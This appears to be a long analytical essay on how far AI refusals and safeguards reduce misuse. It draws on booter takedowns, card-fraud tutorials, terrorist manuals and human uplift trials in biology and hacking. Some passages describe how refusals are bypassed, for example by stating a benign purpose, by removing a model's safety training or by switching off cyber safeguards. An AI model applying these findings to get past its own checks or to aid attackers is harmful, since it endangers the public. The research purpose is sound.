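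### A warning next to the search results

From late December 2017 to June 2018, the UK's National Crime Agency (NCA) bought Google advertisements that told people searching for booters that denial-of-service attacks are illegal. Only users in the UK aged 16 to 24 saw them. The campaign was much cheaper, at a few thousand pounds.

Attacks on the UK stopped growing while attacks on the US continued to climb. With both countries' counts set to 100 in June 2016, the slope of the UK trend fell from 3.2 in 2017 to −0.1 during the campaign, while the US slope rose from 5.3 to 6.8. UK attacks began to grow again a few months after the advertisements ended. The pattern makes sense if the campaign mostly deterred new customers, since existing ones didn't need to search for a booter.

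This evidence comes from one campaign in one country, and a British court sentenced a man over vDOS in the month the campaign began. The data also show victims' locations, which the researchers treat as a fair guide to attackers' locations because online games tend to match players within a country. Police elsewhere in Europe have since copied the campaign, with mixed short-term results.

### The takedowns of 2022 and 2023

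In December 2022 the FBI seized the domains of 48 large booters, about half of those operating, and in May 2023 American authorities seized the domains of 11, most of them for the second time. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) measured what happened next in *Assessing the Aftermath*. Some of the researchers had helped the police choose targets, and they hosted the warning page shown on the seized sites. This gave them unusually good data and some stake in the outcome, though their results are hardly flattering.

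Twenty-five of the booters seized in December came back, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 seized in May returned, typically in under two days. Most used almost the same name as before, but the sites that returned after December drew 80% to 90% fewer visits than the originals.

Vu and colleagues put the drop in attacks after the December takedown at 20% to 40%. It lasted six weeks at most. The May takedown had no clear effect. They also checked the previous Christmas, when there had been no takedown. Converted to percentages, their regression coefficients give these changes:

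| Source of data | After the December 2022 takedown | Christmas 2021, no takedown |
|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch decoys | −39% | −37% |
| AmpPot decoys | −43% | +24% (not significant) |
| Netscout, a security company (bounced attacks only) | −16% | −18% |
| Booters' own figures | −13% | −9% (not significant) |

In two of the four datasets, attacks fell about as much at an ordinary Christmas as they did after the largest booter takedown up to then, so Vu and colleagues accept that their estimate of the takedown's effect is an upper bound. Police had timed these takedowns for Christmas because they expected more attacks over the holidays.

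The same doubt applies to the 2018 dip. Every late December in the earlier study's data fell inside a dip that the model attributed to some event, so the model had no Christmas without such a dip for comparison. But the 2018 dip lasted until late February, too long for a holiday lull.

### Casual buyers and persistent sellers

The typical booter customer isn't very committed, which helps explain why someone who could find another booter in minutes would give up. For the 2021 study, Collier and colleagues interviewed nine booter providers and read messages from 236 chat channels. They found that the market depends on a stream of young people who buy a few attacks and then lose interest. Vu and colleagues saw signs of the same thing in the traffic to seized sites. Only about 2% of visits came through a public proxy or similar service that hides the visitor's address, and none came through Tor,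 the best-known anonymity network. Three-quarters of the internet addresses they logged visited just one of the seized sites.

Switching payment methods is another small obstacle. After PayPal shut accounts linked to booters, only 11% of the vDOS customers who had paid through PayPal switched to Bitcoin, according to research that Collier and colleagues cite. Some of the rest may have gone to a competitor, and vDOS probably stayed profitable, but many customers evidently didn't think an attack was worth the trouble of learning to use a cryptocurrency.

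Sellers have more reason to persist. A new domain costs little, and some operators keep spares. Their weak point is running the servers, tedious work that only the larger booters keep up for long. Many smaller ones resell a larger booter's capacity, and one provider told the researchers that 70% of his capacity came from other sites. Several server managers quit after the FBI's 2018 operation, and booters that had relied on them failed too.

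The difference between casual and committed customers may also explain why the May 2023 takedown failed. Visits fell by 70% at the booters that had returned after December but recovered in two weeks, which suggests that the remaining customers were determined.

APNIC's *Global DDoS-for-hire takedown* (2023) compares takedowns to cutting heads off a hydra, and over a year or so the comparison is fair. After the December 2022 takedown, the two biggest booters carried on, new small ones opened, and attacks soon passed their earlier level. But attacks first fell by 30% for six weeks, which would hardly have happened if customers had simply moved to the next site. That fall amounts to nearly two weeks' worth of attacks, or somewhat less after allowing for Christmas. The benefit is modest, and police have to keep repeating takedowns to sustain it. Vu and colleagues argue that turning a mass-market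 crime into "a problem of skilled individuals" would be a success.

### The market in 2026

Police have since stepped up the approach. An April 2026 operation involving 21 countries led to four arrests and took down 53 domains, and police sent more than 75,000 warning emails and letters to suspected customers, as The Brussels Times reported in *Europol-backed crackdown on DDoS-for-hire users targets 75,000 in global bust* (2026). The U.S. Justice Department announced a new accompanying search-advertising campaign in *U.S. authorities conduct cyber operations as part of global crackdown*. Two of the seized services each claimed to launch tens of thousands of attacks a day.

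In September the FBI seized domains of NightmareStresser, which customers had used for hundreds of thousands of attacks, according to *FBI takes down one of the longest-running DDoS-for-hire services* (Markovic, 2026). The service had already lost a domain in 2022. *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform* (Greig, 2026) cites an estimate of more than 550,000 users. The market has survived eight years of takedowns. It is harder to say whether it is smaller than it would have been without them, because the announcements give numbers of domains, letters and arrests but not the change in attacks.

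### Takedowns and refusals

The booter evidence suggests that friction can still deter people when anyone can buy a technique. Removing a list of sellers or a familiar way to pay seems to have put off many people who had other options. An AI provider's refusals and bans could have a similar effect on people with a passing interest in causing harm. The provider also hears from them when they first ask how to do it, which is about when the NCA's advertisements reached their audience. But those advertisements specifically warned that the act was a crime and that the police were paying attention, so a refusal that merely declines to help may deter fewer people.

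A takedown also affects each customer more than a refusal does. It removes a supplier that carried out the whole attack, and when Webstresser closed, its customers lost their accounts and any money left in them. A refusal removes only one of several sources of help, so one company's refusals should have a smaller effect than a takedown unless most other convenient models also refuse. The HackForums closure is more like a refusal because it left the suppliers in business and only made them harder to find.

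On the other hand, a takedown happens once and sellers can recover from it, whereas refusals continue for as long as the provider maintains them, as the search advertisements did while the NCA paid for them. People might still learn which models will help, much as booter customers found new sites. The booter studies can't show whether this will happen, though the same research group has since examined what members of cybercrime forums say about AI.

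How much a safeguard prevents also depends on the type of harm. Booters do their damage through a very large number of small attacks, so driving away casual customers prevents much of it, but does little to stop the most powerful attackers. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that American, Canadian and German authorities disrupted four botnets in March 2026. The botnets were made up of more than three million hijacked devices and could knock almost any target offline. Where a few people like those botnets' operators could do most of the harm, a safeguard that mainly deters casual users would prevent little of it.

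## Fraud tutorials and terrorist manuals

Booter customers buy an attack that someone else carries out, while readers of a guide still have to do the work themselves. Sceptics of refusals tend to assume that this difference is small, because they treat the text as the part that matters. Studies of card-fraud tutorials and terrorist manuals offer some evidence of how much written instructions help people, though they cover the guides in much more detail than what happened to readers who tried to use them.

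### What the card-fraud tutorials covered

Carding is the trade in stolen payment card details and their conversion into money or goods. Van Hardeveld, Webber and O'Hara (2016) reported in *Discovering credit card fraud methods in online tutorials* that tutorials give members of criminal forums "all the information needed" to take part. They found that police would have few chances to intervene if a reader followed the usual route meticulously, but that departures from it were not uncommon.

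Van Hardeveld's doctoral thesis, *Deviating from the cybercriminal script* (2018), gives the fullest account of the research. He studied 25 tutorials found through a single thread on an anonymous market's forum in late 2015. Sellers had once charged for some of them, but by then all 25 were free. The user who started the thread had collected leaked copies because newcomers were still paying high prices for guides they could get for nothing. Van Hardeveld did not buy any tutorials, to avoid giving money to criminals, so his sample leaves out whatever sellers still kept exclusive, which was presumably the better material.

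Van Hardeveld used crime script analysis, which breaks a crime into stages in the order an offender goes through them. Together, the guides covered hiding one's identity, buying card details, choosing where to use them, cashing out and tidying up afterwards. None described the first stage, so van Hardeveld had to infer it. Before readers could use the advice, they had to find the right forum, set up an account and obtain a currency that sellers would accept.

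The sample can't show how quickly the guides aged. For 13 of the 25, the only known date was when they were posted on a forum, so van Hardeveld did not try to trace changes over time. Two documents do show signs of ageing. One is a 2013 guide that dealt with Mt. Gox, a Bitcoin exchange that collapsed in early 2014, and the other is a police account of methods from the early 2000s. Van Hardeveld expected security advice in particular to go out of date as police made arrests and the tools changed.

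Publishing a method can also reduce how long it works. In Help Net Security's *Assessing the habits and tactics of organized credit card fraud gangs*, an executive at the security company Digital Shadows described fraud courses as a reaction to better defences. He added that they expose criminals' methods, which helps card companies adjust.

### What readers still had to find

Even with a current guide, carders had to solve many problems themselves. Van Hardeveld's list of their main problems includes checking that stolen cards work, deciding whom to trust and judging whether advice on the forums is correct. One tutorial mentioned hundreds of ways to cash out a card, which is little help to a beginner who needs one that currently works. More recently, F-Secure's *Carding in 2025* described a community where tutorials were plentiful but using stolen cards was still far harder than stealing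 them. This is weak evidence because F-Secure sells security products, but it is consistent with the earlier evidence.

Tutorial prices are some evidence of what was scarce. According to van Hardeveld, beginners' tutorials generally cost less than $100, while specialised ones could cost several thousand dollars and sometimes came with personal guidance and training. Buyers paid part of the difference for a method that few others knew, so it doesn't measure the value of a teacher. Still, some sellers thought a teacher was worth adding to the text, and forum members still prefer to learn from one another now that chatbots are available.

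Van Hardeveld also interviewed 19 experts from police forces, banks and the security industry about the mistakes carders make. These included laziness, overconfidence and trusting the wrong people, none of which a better-written guide would fix. But the experts mostly knew about offenders who had been noticed, and carders who read guides carefully are less likely to be noticed.

Nobody knows how many readers succeeded. Van Hardeveld couldn't even establish how many people had used the guides. Washington State University's *Understanding cybercrime marketplaces* reports a study by Kigerl of 10,714 users of two carding forums. Most wanted free samples, malicious code and tutorials, and only a fraction bought or sold anything. Some of the others may have bought cards elsewhere, but many probably collected guides and did nothing with them. The number of people who read a guide is therefore a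 poor estimate of *n*, the number who would attempt the crime.

### Kenney's argument about manuals

A carder who makes a mistake may lose a few dollars and try again. Terrorists have fewer chances to learn this way, and the political scientist Michael Kenney argued in *Beyond the Internet* (2010) that this makes manuals much less useful to them than people assume. He challenged the view that militants could train for attacks online without camps or practical experience. He argued that the internet is good at spreading what the Greeks called *techne*, technical knowledge that an author can set out in explicit steps and that is the same everywhere. It is bad at spreading *mētis*, the practical knowledge that people gain by doing something, often in a particular place.

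Much of *mētis* is what philosophers call tacit knowledge, know-how that people can't fully put into words. A baker can write down a recipe but not exactly how the dough should feel, which a pupil learns by handling it. Even a thorough manual can't pass on tacit knowledge, because its author couldn't write it down.

Kenney based his argument on five months of fieldwork in Britain and Spain, where he interviewed militants, police officers and intelligence analysts and read court documents. His clearest comparison, in *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy*, is between two plots in Britain. In 2007, a group that included medical doctors tried and failed to set off car bombs in London and Glasgow. In 2005, men whom Kenney describes as petty criminals had killed 56 people in London, including themselves. The doctors were better educated, but in Kenney's account they lacked the 2005 bombers'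 practical skill.

The comparison is imperfect because two of the 2005 bombers had trained in Pakistan. Kenney argues that the training only added to what they already knew from living in Britain, such as how to move around and buy what they needed without attracting attention. He explains the 2004 Madrid train bombings similarly. Several of the plotters had lived in Spain for years, and some had drug-trafficking experience and contacts, one of whom was a former miner who could get explosives.

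His September 11 example is about everyday competence. Al-Qaeda first chose two veterans of its camps and of the war in Bosnia as pilots. They needed help from local residents and struggled even to rent a flat in California, let alone learn English and complete flight training. The men who replaced them had lived in Germany for years and already knew how to get by in the West.

These cases involve two kinds of knowledge, and AI can help more with one than the other. Hands-on skill is tacit, and reading more text does little to improve it. Knowing how to rent a flat in a foreign country can mostly be written down, but a manual's writer doesn't know which country the reader will be in or what will go wrong there. A chatbot could plausibly have helped the two veterans with their English and their lease, though it couldn't have given them years of experience in the West.

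Kenney also explains that militants can't easily make up for a lack of skill, because practising exposes them to the police and to suspicious neighbours. Some trainers responded by letting students fire a weapon or set off a device only on the last day, which was safer but taught them less. Poorly trained people make mistakes that alert officers can spot before an attack.

### Attackers who learned from text

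Some court cases fit Kenney's argument less well. The federal indictment of Dzhokhar Tsarnaev, who bombed the Boston Marathon with his brother in 2013 and killed three people, alleged that he had downloaded a copy of an al-Qaeda magazine containing bomb-making instructions. Prosecutors later wrote in a court filing that the brothers would have found the bombs difficult to make without training or help. But investigators never publicly identified a helper, so the brothers may have relied mostly on written instructions.

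Anders Behring Breivik, who killed eight people with a bomb in Oslo in 2011, told a Norwegian court that he had learned bomb-making from the internet. He had no instructor, but he worked undisturbed for weeks on a rented farm and tested a small charge there. This gave him the practice that Kenney considers essential. Surveillance makes such practice harder only when police know whom to watch.

Both cases show that some people can go from instructions to an attack without attending a training camp. They don't show how often this happens, because people who read instructions and gave up rarely appear in court records. Kenney's evidence, by contrast, underrepresents people who can learn this way. He studied Islamist militants, but among convicted terrorists, those on the extreme right have been more likely to learn online. He also wrote before chatbots existed, when learning online meant using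 documents, videos and advice from strangers on forums.

I think Kenney is right about most readers, but wrong if he means that manuals are harmless. A guide that helps only one reader in ten thousand can still lead to deaths, and a better teacher might have helped the other 9,999.

### From a manual to a conversation

Unlike a manual, a language model can respond to a reader's questions and failures. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) cites a warning from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that AI could help non-state groups acquire biological agents faster by troubleshooting failed experiments. This concern would remain even if every fact were already online.

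A simple calculation shows why help with mistakes can matter so much. Suppose a task has *k* steps, each of which goes wrong with probability *q*, and the person can repair a failed step with probability *r*. The chance of finishing is

(1 − *q*(1 − *r*))^*k*

In an invented example, a task has eight steps, each with a 30% chance of going wrong. A reader who can repair one failure in ten will finish about 8% of the time. If advice from a model raises that to one failure in two, the same reader with the same guide will finish about 27% of the time. For a task with only one step, the same advice would raise the chance from 73% to 85%, a much smaller proportional increase. So even when a guide contains every instruction, a model can still provide a large marginal uplift if the task is long and the model's advice works.

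The second condition is the doubtful one, because a person can ask for help only with a failure they notice and can describe. A failing computer program often prints an error message, which the user can copy to the model. In hands-on work, the person may not know that anything has gone wrong, or may lack the experience to judge the problem and so describe it badly. Advice should therefore raise *r* more for writing software than for hands-on work. A model that can interpret photographs narrows this gap somewhat, but it can't do the work itself.

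Several specialists expect AI's effect on terrorism to be modest. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* (Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin, 2026) argues that many predicted threats are still hypothetical, and that terrorists have historically preferred technology that is cheap, accessible, reliable and easy to adapt. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts results that are "cumulative rather than revolutionary". The historical point seems right, but it is an odd source of reassurance because chatbots are cheap, accessible and easy to use. Their reliability is less certain, especially on tasks where a confident wrong answer could injure the user.

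A recent court case shows how hard it is to isolate a model's contribution. In May 2025, a bomb exploded outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing the bomber. A federal complaint stated that he had used an AI chat program to research explosives. It also accused another man of supplying him with chemicals, and described the two experimenting together in a garage. Because the bomber also had materials, a companion and practice, we can't tell from the case whether he could have built the bomb without the model.

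### How models respond to terrorist requests

The first question is whether models refuse to give this kind of help. In July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorists' use of the internet, published a pilot test of 27 models, 23 open-weight and four closed. The pilot covered 26 of the 152 ways to misuse AI for terrorism that the organisation had listed. Testers wrote each request in three versions, one giving a harmful purpose, one no particular purpose and one a benign purpose such as research. They sent each request once, without a jailbreak or any follow-up, and graded nearly 2,500 answers.

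The models refused outright 57% of the time. In another 15% of cases, they began with a refusal or warning and then helped. They refused about 80% of requests about explosives, but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about operational security and some kinds of planning. They complied with 17% of requests with a stated harmful purpose, and 42% of the same requests with a stated research purpose.

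Two of the 27 models in these averages were copies from which third parties had removed the safety training, and they complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If every model received the same number of requests, the other 25 refused about 61% outright. Most of those 25 were also open-weight, so the averages don't reliably show how a leading hosted service would respond. Some models did much better than others, and Anthropic's Claude, which is hosted, and Falcon3, which is open-weight, ranked safest.

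The effect of the stated purpose supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that a model often can't tell what its answer is for. It also means some refusals do very little to slow people down, since someone may get the withheld answer by lying about why they want it.

The pilot's more important limit here is that testers took only the first answer, so they used the models much as a reader uses a manual. The test can't show whether a model would keep helping someone through weeks of failures, which is where it would differ most from a guide. Long projects may be easier to detect than single questions. Someone who describes a half-finished device and asks why it doesn't work reveals more than someone who asks a general chemistry question, and a provider that monitors accounts can compare that request with earlier ones. The person can split the conversation between accounts or services, but that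 takes effort and makes the advice worse, because each conversation covers only part of the problem.

Kenney's dilemma applies to hosted models because someone who wants help with mistakes has to reveal them, and the provider may notice. With a downloaded model, there is nobody to notice, so the user can ask as often as they like. They still have to obtain materials and practise, which may attract attention.

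The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, assumes that such an attack is a credible concern and examines what mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to it. It presents two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major cyber, biological or chemical attack of this kind may occur. Falsifiable predictions are useful in this debate because both sides can explain almost any incident afterwards. But predictions about how an attack would unfold can't show how much a model adds to what a determined person could already do.

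Experimental tests of the tacit-knowledge argument have begun to measure whether a model can supply what a guide leaves out. A guide's existence shows only that the text is available, and in card fraud and terrorism many readers seem to have lacked something else. If a model can supply part of it, a refusal withholds help that the guide never contained. If it can't, the refusal prevents little, and would prevent just as little if nobody had written the guide.

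## Trials of what an AI model adds for beginners who have the internet

Human uplift studies can test directly whether a model supplies what written sources leave out. Researchers recruit beginners, randomly assign them to two groups and give everyone the same task. One group has the internet, and the other has the internet and an AI model, ideally with its refusals removed. Because the assignment is random, a difference between the groups that is too large to be luck is good evidence that the model caused it.

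The success rate of the group with only the internet estimates the baseline, *B*, and the success rate of the group that also has the model estimates *U*. The difference between *B* and *U* is the marginal uplift, which is the most a refusal could prevent.

A trial that leaves a model's refusals on measures how much help gets past them, which is easy to confuse with how much the model could help without them. If people with the safeguarded model do no better than people with a search engine, either the model can't help with the task or its refusals are working, and the result doesn't show which.

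RAND (a research institute) and OpenAI published the best-known early trials in 2024. Both tested whether AI models help people plan a biological attack, and neither found a statistically significant benefit. RAND's participants used public chatbots and had trouble with refusals, while OpenAI's used a research version of GPT-4 that refused less. On OpenAI's ten-point accuracy scale, biology experts gained 0.88 points and students gained 0.25. Models have improved so much since then that these results are mainly of historical interest.

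### Eight weeks in a laboratory

A plan that looks good on paper can still fail in the laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial so far that involved real laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks. Together, the tasks resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but used harmless materials. Most participants were undergraduates, and half studied a biological science, so they knew more than a random member of the public.

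Participants had no teacher or written procedure, and had to work out which supplies to request from a list that included irrelevant ones. The internet group could use websites, textbooks, forums and videos, but firewalls blocked AI tools. The model group could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the separate safety filters switched off. Any refusals trained into the models presumably remained, but they probably didn't interfere much with such innocent tasks.

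The main measure was how many participants completed a core sequence of three tasks. The table compares the results with what people had expected. It also shows the task where the models seemed to help most.

| | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Core sequence, researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Core sequence, outside forecasters' prediction | 12.0% | 27.0% |
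| Core sequence, result | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Growing cells, result | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 62.5% | 79.7% |

The core result rests on nine successes, five in the internet group and four in the model group. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the model group's success rate to the internet group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting success by about three-quarters or more than doubling it.

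The model group did better on other measures. It had the higher success rate in four of the five tasks, and it succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. The difference in success rates for growing cells narrowly missed statistical significance in the full groups. It was significant among people who attended regularly, but that comparison is less trustworthy because people decided whether to keep coming after they knew which group they were in. Hong and colleagues also broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had the higher completion rate on 21 of them.

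Because the numbers were small, Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model. On a typical task, the AI group's estimated success rate was 1.42 times the internet group's, with a 95% credible interval (the range that probably contains the true value) from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison. They call the benefit modest, which is fair for a single task. But if someone had to complete three tasks in a row, and AI made success at each 1.42 times as likely, independently of the others, the chance of finishing all three would nearly triple (1.42³ ≈ 2.9). The core sequence showed no sign of such an effect, though the trial could easily have missed one.

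### How much a trial this size can miss

Hong and colleagues chose the size of their trial on the assumption that far more people would finish. They wanted a 90% chance of detecting a real benefit with a one-sided test at the 5% level. The number of people needed in each group is then roughly

8.56 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the true success rates of the two groups. The planning assumptions of 18.8% and 40.4% give 72, close to the 75 that they aimed for. If the internet group's true rate is 6.6%, however, a trial would need about 350 people per group to detect a doubling. By their own calculation, Hong and colleagues had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

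So the trial makes it very unlikely that even 27% of beginners with a mid-2025 model could finish the sequence, let alone 40%. It doesn't rule out a doubling of a low success rate, which could mean many more victims if the task were a crime that thousands of people attempt.

### Clumsy hands or bad advice?

The obvious explanation for the result is tacit knowledge, the know-how that text can't fully convey. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because videos show how to do the physical steps. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, the model group came to see the models as less helpful, while the internet group grew more convinced that a model would have helped them.

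In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) offer a second explanation, that the models were often wrong. With colleagues at RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, they went back to the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. They focused on a DNA assembly task because participants could make the first choices entirely at a computer. It was also the only task in which the model group did not have the higher success rate.

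Sixty people in the model group requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly. But many had requested several options, and their notebooks showed that they then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people ended up with a plan that could have worked. Twelve of them succeeded, which is 41% of the 29 but about 21% of the original 56.

If all 60 participants had started with a workable plan and then done as well as those who did, about 25 would have succeeded. That estimate is probably too high, since people who got the plan right may also have been more careful at the bench. Still, it suggests that a good part of the failure came from the models' advice rather than the participants' lab work, and the advice improves with each new model. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and handle badly worded questions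 better, and they expect future trials to find more uplift. That expectation is reasonable, but better answers to old questions don't guarantee that more people will finish.

### Why written plans give larger effects

Anthropic found a much larger effect in 2025 when it tested Claude Opus 4 on planning. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes how groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Anthropic reported that scores with Opus 4 were about 2.5 times as high as with the internet alone.

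The exact figure is uncertain because each group had so few people, but Anthropic took results of this kind seriously enough to release Opus 4 with stronger protections, a decision it described as precautionary. It later explained that, based on its tests, it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education develop such weapons.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, also found a large effect on written work. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that non-experts who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory procedure, compared with people who had only the internet. The confidence interval, 2.8 to 7.9, excludes a small effect. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported this as "almost five times more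 likely", which overstates it, because odds are not the same as chances. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean 34% of the model group, or 3.4 times the success rate. If 40% had succeeded, it would mean 76%, or 1.9 times the success rate.

The same caution applies to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), in which beginners tried to solve biology problems at a computer. Its headline figure, that a model made them 4.16 times more accurate, is also an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, which is still a far clearer gain than anyone has shown in hands-on lab work. But written work doesn't guarantee a large effect. On one set of problems, which called for long written answers about virology, Zhang and colleagues found no benefit, with the internet group scoring 0.58 and the model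 group 0.53.

Results on written plans and in the lab differ partly because of how plans are scored. A plan with eight good sections out of ten may score 80%, but a lab procedure with two wrong steps out of ten will often produce nothing. Written scores can therefore rise considerably before anyone is able to complete the procedure.

The other part comes from who does the work. In a written test, the beginner can hand in the model's answer almost unchanged, which means the test partly measures the model. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often did better than beginners using them, so some beginners evidently made the answers worse. In a laboratory, a person has to carry out every step, and Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners often can't recognise a wrong answer or think of the right follow-up question.

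Planning trials are more informative about people who already have the practical skills and lack only the plan. In a later trial, Anthropic found that experts with Claude Opus 4.5 scored almost twice as high on a written virology task as experts with only the internet. Hong's trial is more relevant to beginners, though it also left out obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the separate tasks into one project. Each of these steps would lower the chance of success for both groups.

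AISI may have contrary evidence. Transformer quotes it as saying that, in its internal studies, novices with access to a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks. AISI says it hopes to publish more of this work. Without the numbers, outsiders can't tell how many novices succeeded or whether they would have succeeded with just a search engine.

Even a well-measured uplift doesn't translate directly into harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that if a future repeat of Hong's trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. They evidently thought that other obstacles would remain. Their figure is a judgment that can't be checked against experience.

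### Beginners learning to hack

Computer attacks take more hands-on work than writing a plan but less than working at a lab bench. Everything happens on a screen, but someone using a chatbot still has to enter the commands and interpret the output. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a test, commissioned by AISI and run by RAND, of how much chatbots help. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people of differing skill attempted three simulated attacks, each a chain of steps. Half had AI models and half did not.

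Most differences between results with and without AI were statistically insignificant, and almost nobody completed the harder attacks either way. On the easiest attack, AI raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with a technical background. Novices gained most on the opening questions. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning AI gave people enough basic knowledge and motivation to keep going.

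The models in this trial still had their safeguards. Half of the people with AI access met refusals, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up messages. That slowed them down, so the trial probably understates how much an unrestricted model would have helped, and its results can't set an upper limit on what refusals withhold. A third group with unrestricted models would have shown how much difference the refusals made, at least for participants in an exercise, who had no reason to fear a ban.

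A smaller experiment found a clearer benefit. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues had 38 novices make 101 attempts at eight tasks, some with code written by AI models and others with only the internet. ("Script kiddie" is slang for an unskilled attacker who runs other people's programs.) Those with the code got 0.88 of a step further on average, with a confidence interval from 0.16 to 1.71. A second analysis, which treated each task as a separate comparison, also estimated a benefit, but it wasn't statistically significant.

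Weaker participants gained more than stronger ones, although people who do badly once tend to do better next time anyway. The help came as finished code, which could limit the value of refusals. Someone could get such code from a model once and publish it in a guide, and no refusal would affect the people who downloaded it afterwards.

Competition results suggest that beginners don't always benefit from AI. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reported data from Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking exercises. Across 1,078 teams, AI use was associated with better results for experienced teams and worse results for less skilled ones. This is weak evidence against the randomised trials. Only 120 teams used AI, and they weren't randomly assigned to use it, so the less skilled teams that chose it may have differed from those that didn't.

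### When the model no longer needs the beginner

Newer models have made the RAND trial's results out of date. In June 2026, less than a month after those results came out, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that they had given the same challenges to Claude Code, an agent (a program in which a model writes and runs commands itself). Using Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, it solved each challenge in under an hour, and all of them for less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple prompts that required no real knowledge of hacking, and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

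No beginners took part, so this isn't an uplift trial. But almost everyone had failed the harder challenges a few months earlier, even with eight hours and a chatbot. If beginners can run the agent as easily as the researchers did, uplift on those challenges has gone from about zero to nearly complete. Even a sound trial can be out of date by the time people read it.

The challenges were also easier than many real attacks, since the target systems were vulnerable and had nobody defending them. *Beyond Automation* (2026), a November study of penetration testing (authorised break-ins that look for weaknesses), used a harder setting. The researchers recruited 40 people, paired them by experience and gave one person in each pair Claude Code running a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They chose this set-up partly because it seldom refused authorised work. Working alone with the same budget,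 the agent failed to get into any machine on the internal network, so human skill still mattered for that agent in that network.

Stronger models need less human help. UK AISI built a simulated network with tighter security and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every completed run, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result shows what the safeguards on the public versions have to block.

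In cases like this, success depends little on the beginner's skill and mostly on whether they can get a capable agent to accept the job. Refusals and account bans therefore matter more for the strongest hosted models, as long as no freely available agent can do the same work. Biology hasn't reached this point, because somebody still has to do the laboratory work.

### The comparison that is missing

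In all of these trials, the control group had no AI. That made sense when the alternative to a leading chatbot was a search engine. By late 2026, anyone refused by a hosted model can download another one, and AISI estimated a year earlier that the best freely available models were four to eight months behind the leading ones. The results from Hong's model group, which used mid-2025 models, may now be a better measure of the baseline than of what today's leading models would add to it.

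Hong and colleagues gave the control group the whole web but no good tutorial, so participants had to find suitable procedures and decide which to trust. This probably made the models look more useful than they would be to someone who already had a guide. In both the laboratory trial and RAND's hacking trial, much of the benefit came from help with getting started, which a decent tutorial is meant to provide. Help with later failures is harder to replace. A good guide could remove much of the uplift if most of a model's benefit lies in the opening steps, but it might even increase the uplift if the benefit lies in fixing mistakes, because more people would get far enough to need that help. The published results don't separate the two kinds of help well enough to show which is the case.

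People who run these trials know about the moving baseline. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 of them. The interviewees also described models that changed partway through a study and control groups that could easily access AI. One complained that people confuse how well users do with AI today with how well they would do after a few years of practice. The trials are also slow compared with model releases. New models from OpenAI and Anthropic came out during Hong's eight-week trial, and the results appeared six months after the last session. In a post about the trial published by METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, one of the researchers concluded that in-depth studies often don't fit into commercial release cycles.

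A trial to measure what a safeguard prevents would give every participant a good tutorial, a downloadable model and a safeguarded hosted model. A random half would also get the hosted model without its safeguards. The difference in results between the two groups would estimate *U* − *S*, which no trial so far has measured.

The trial would be expensive because good alternatives shrink the gap between the groups, and a smaller gap takes more people to detect. If 20% succeeded with the alternatives and 25% with the unrestricted model, the trial would need about 1,200 people in each group, based on the sample-size formula. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed had a median of 110 participants, and only three had more than 1,000. Researchers could use fewer participants if they counted completed steps, as Hong and Che did, but they would then have to guess how many participants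 would eventually have finished.

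## What cybercrime forums say about AI, 2022 to 2026

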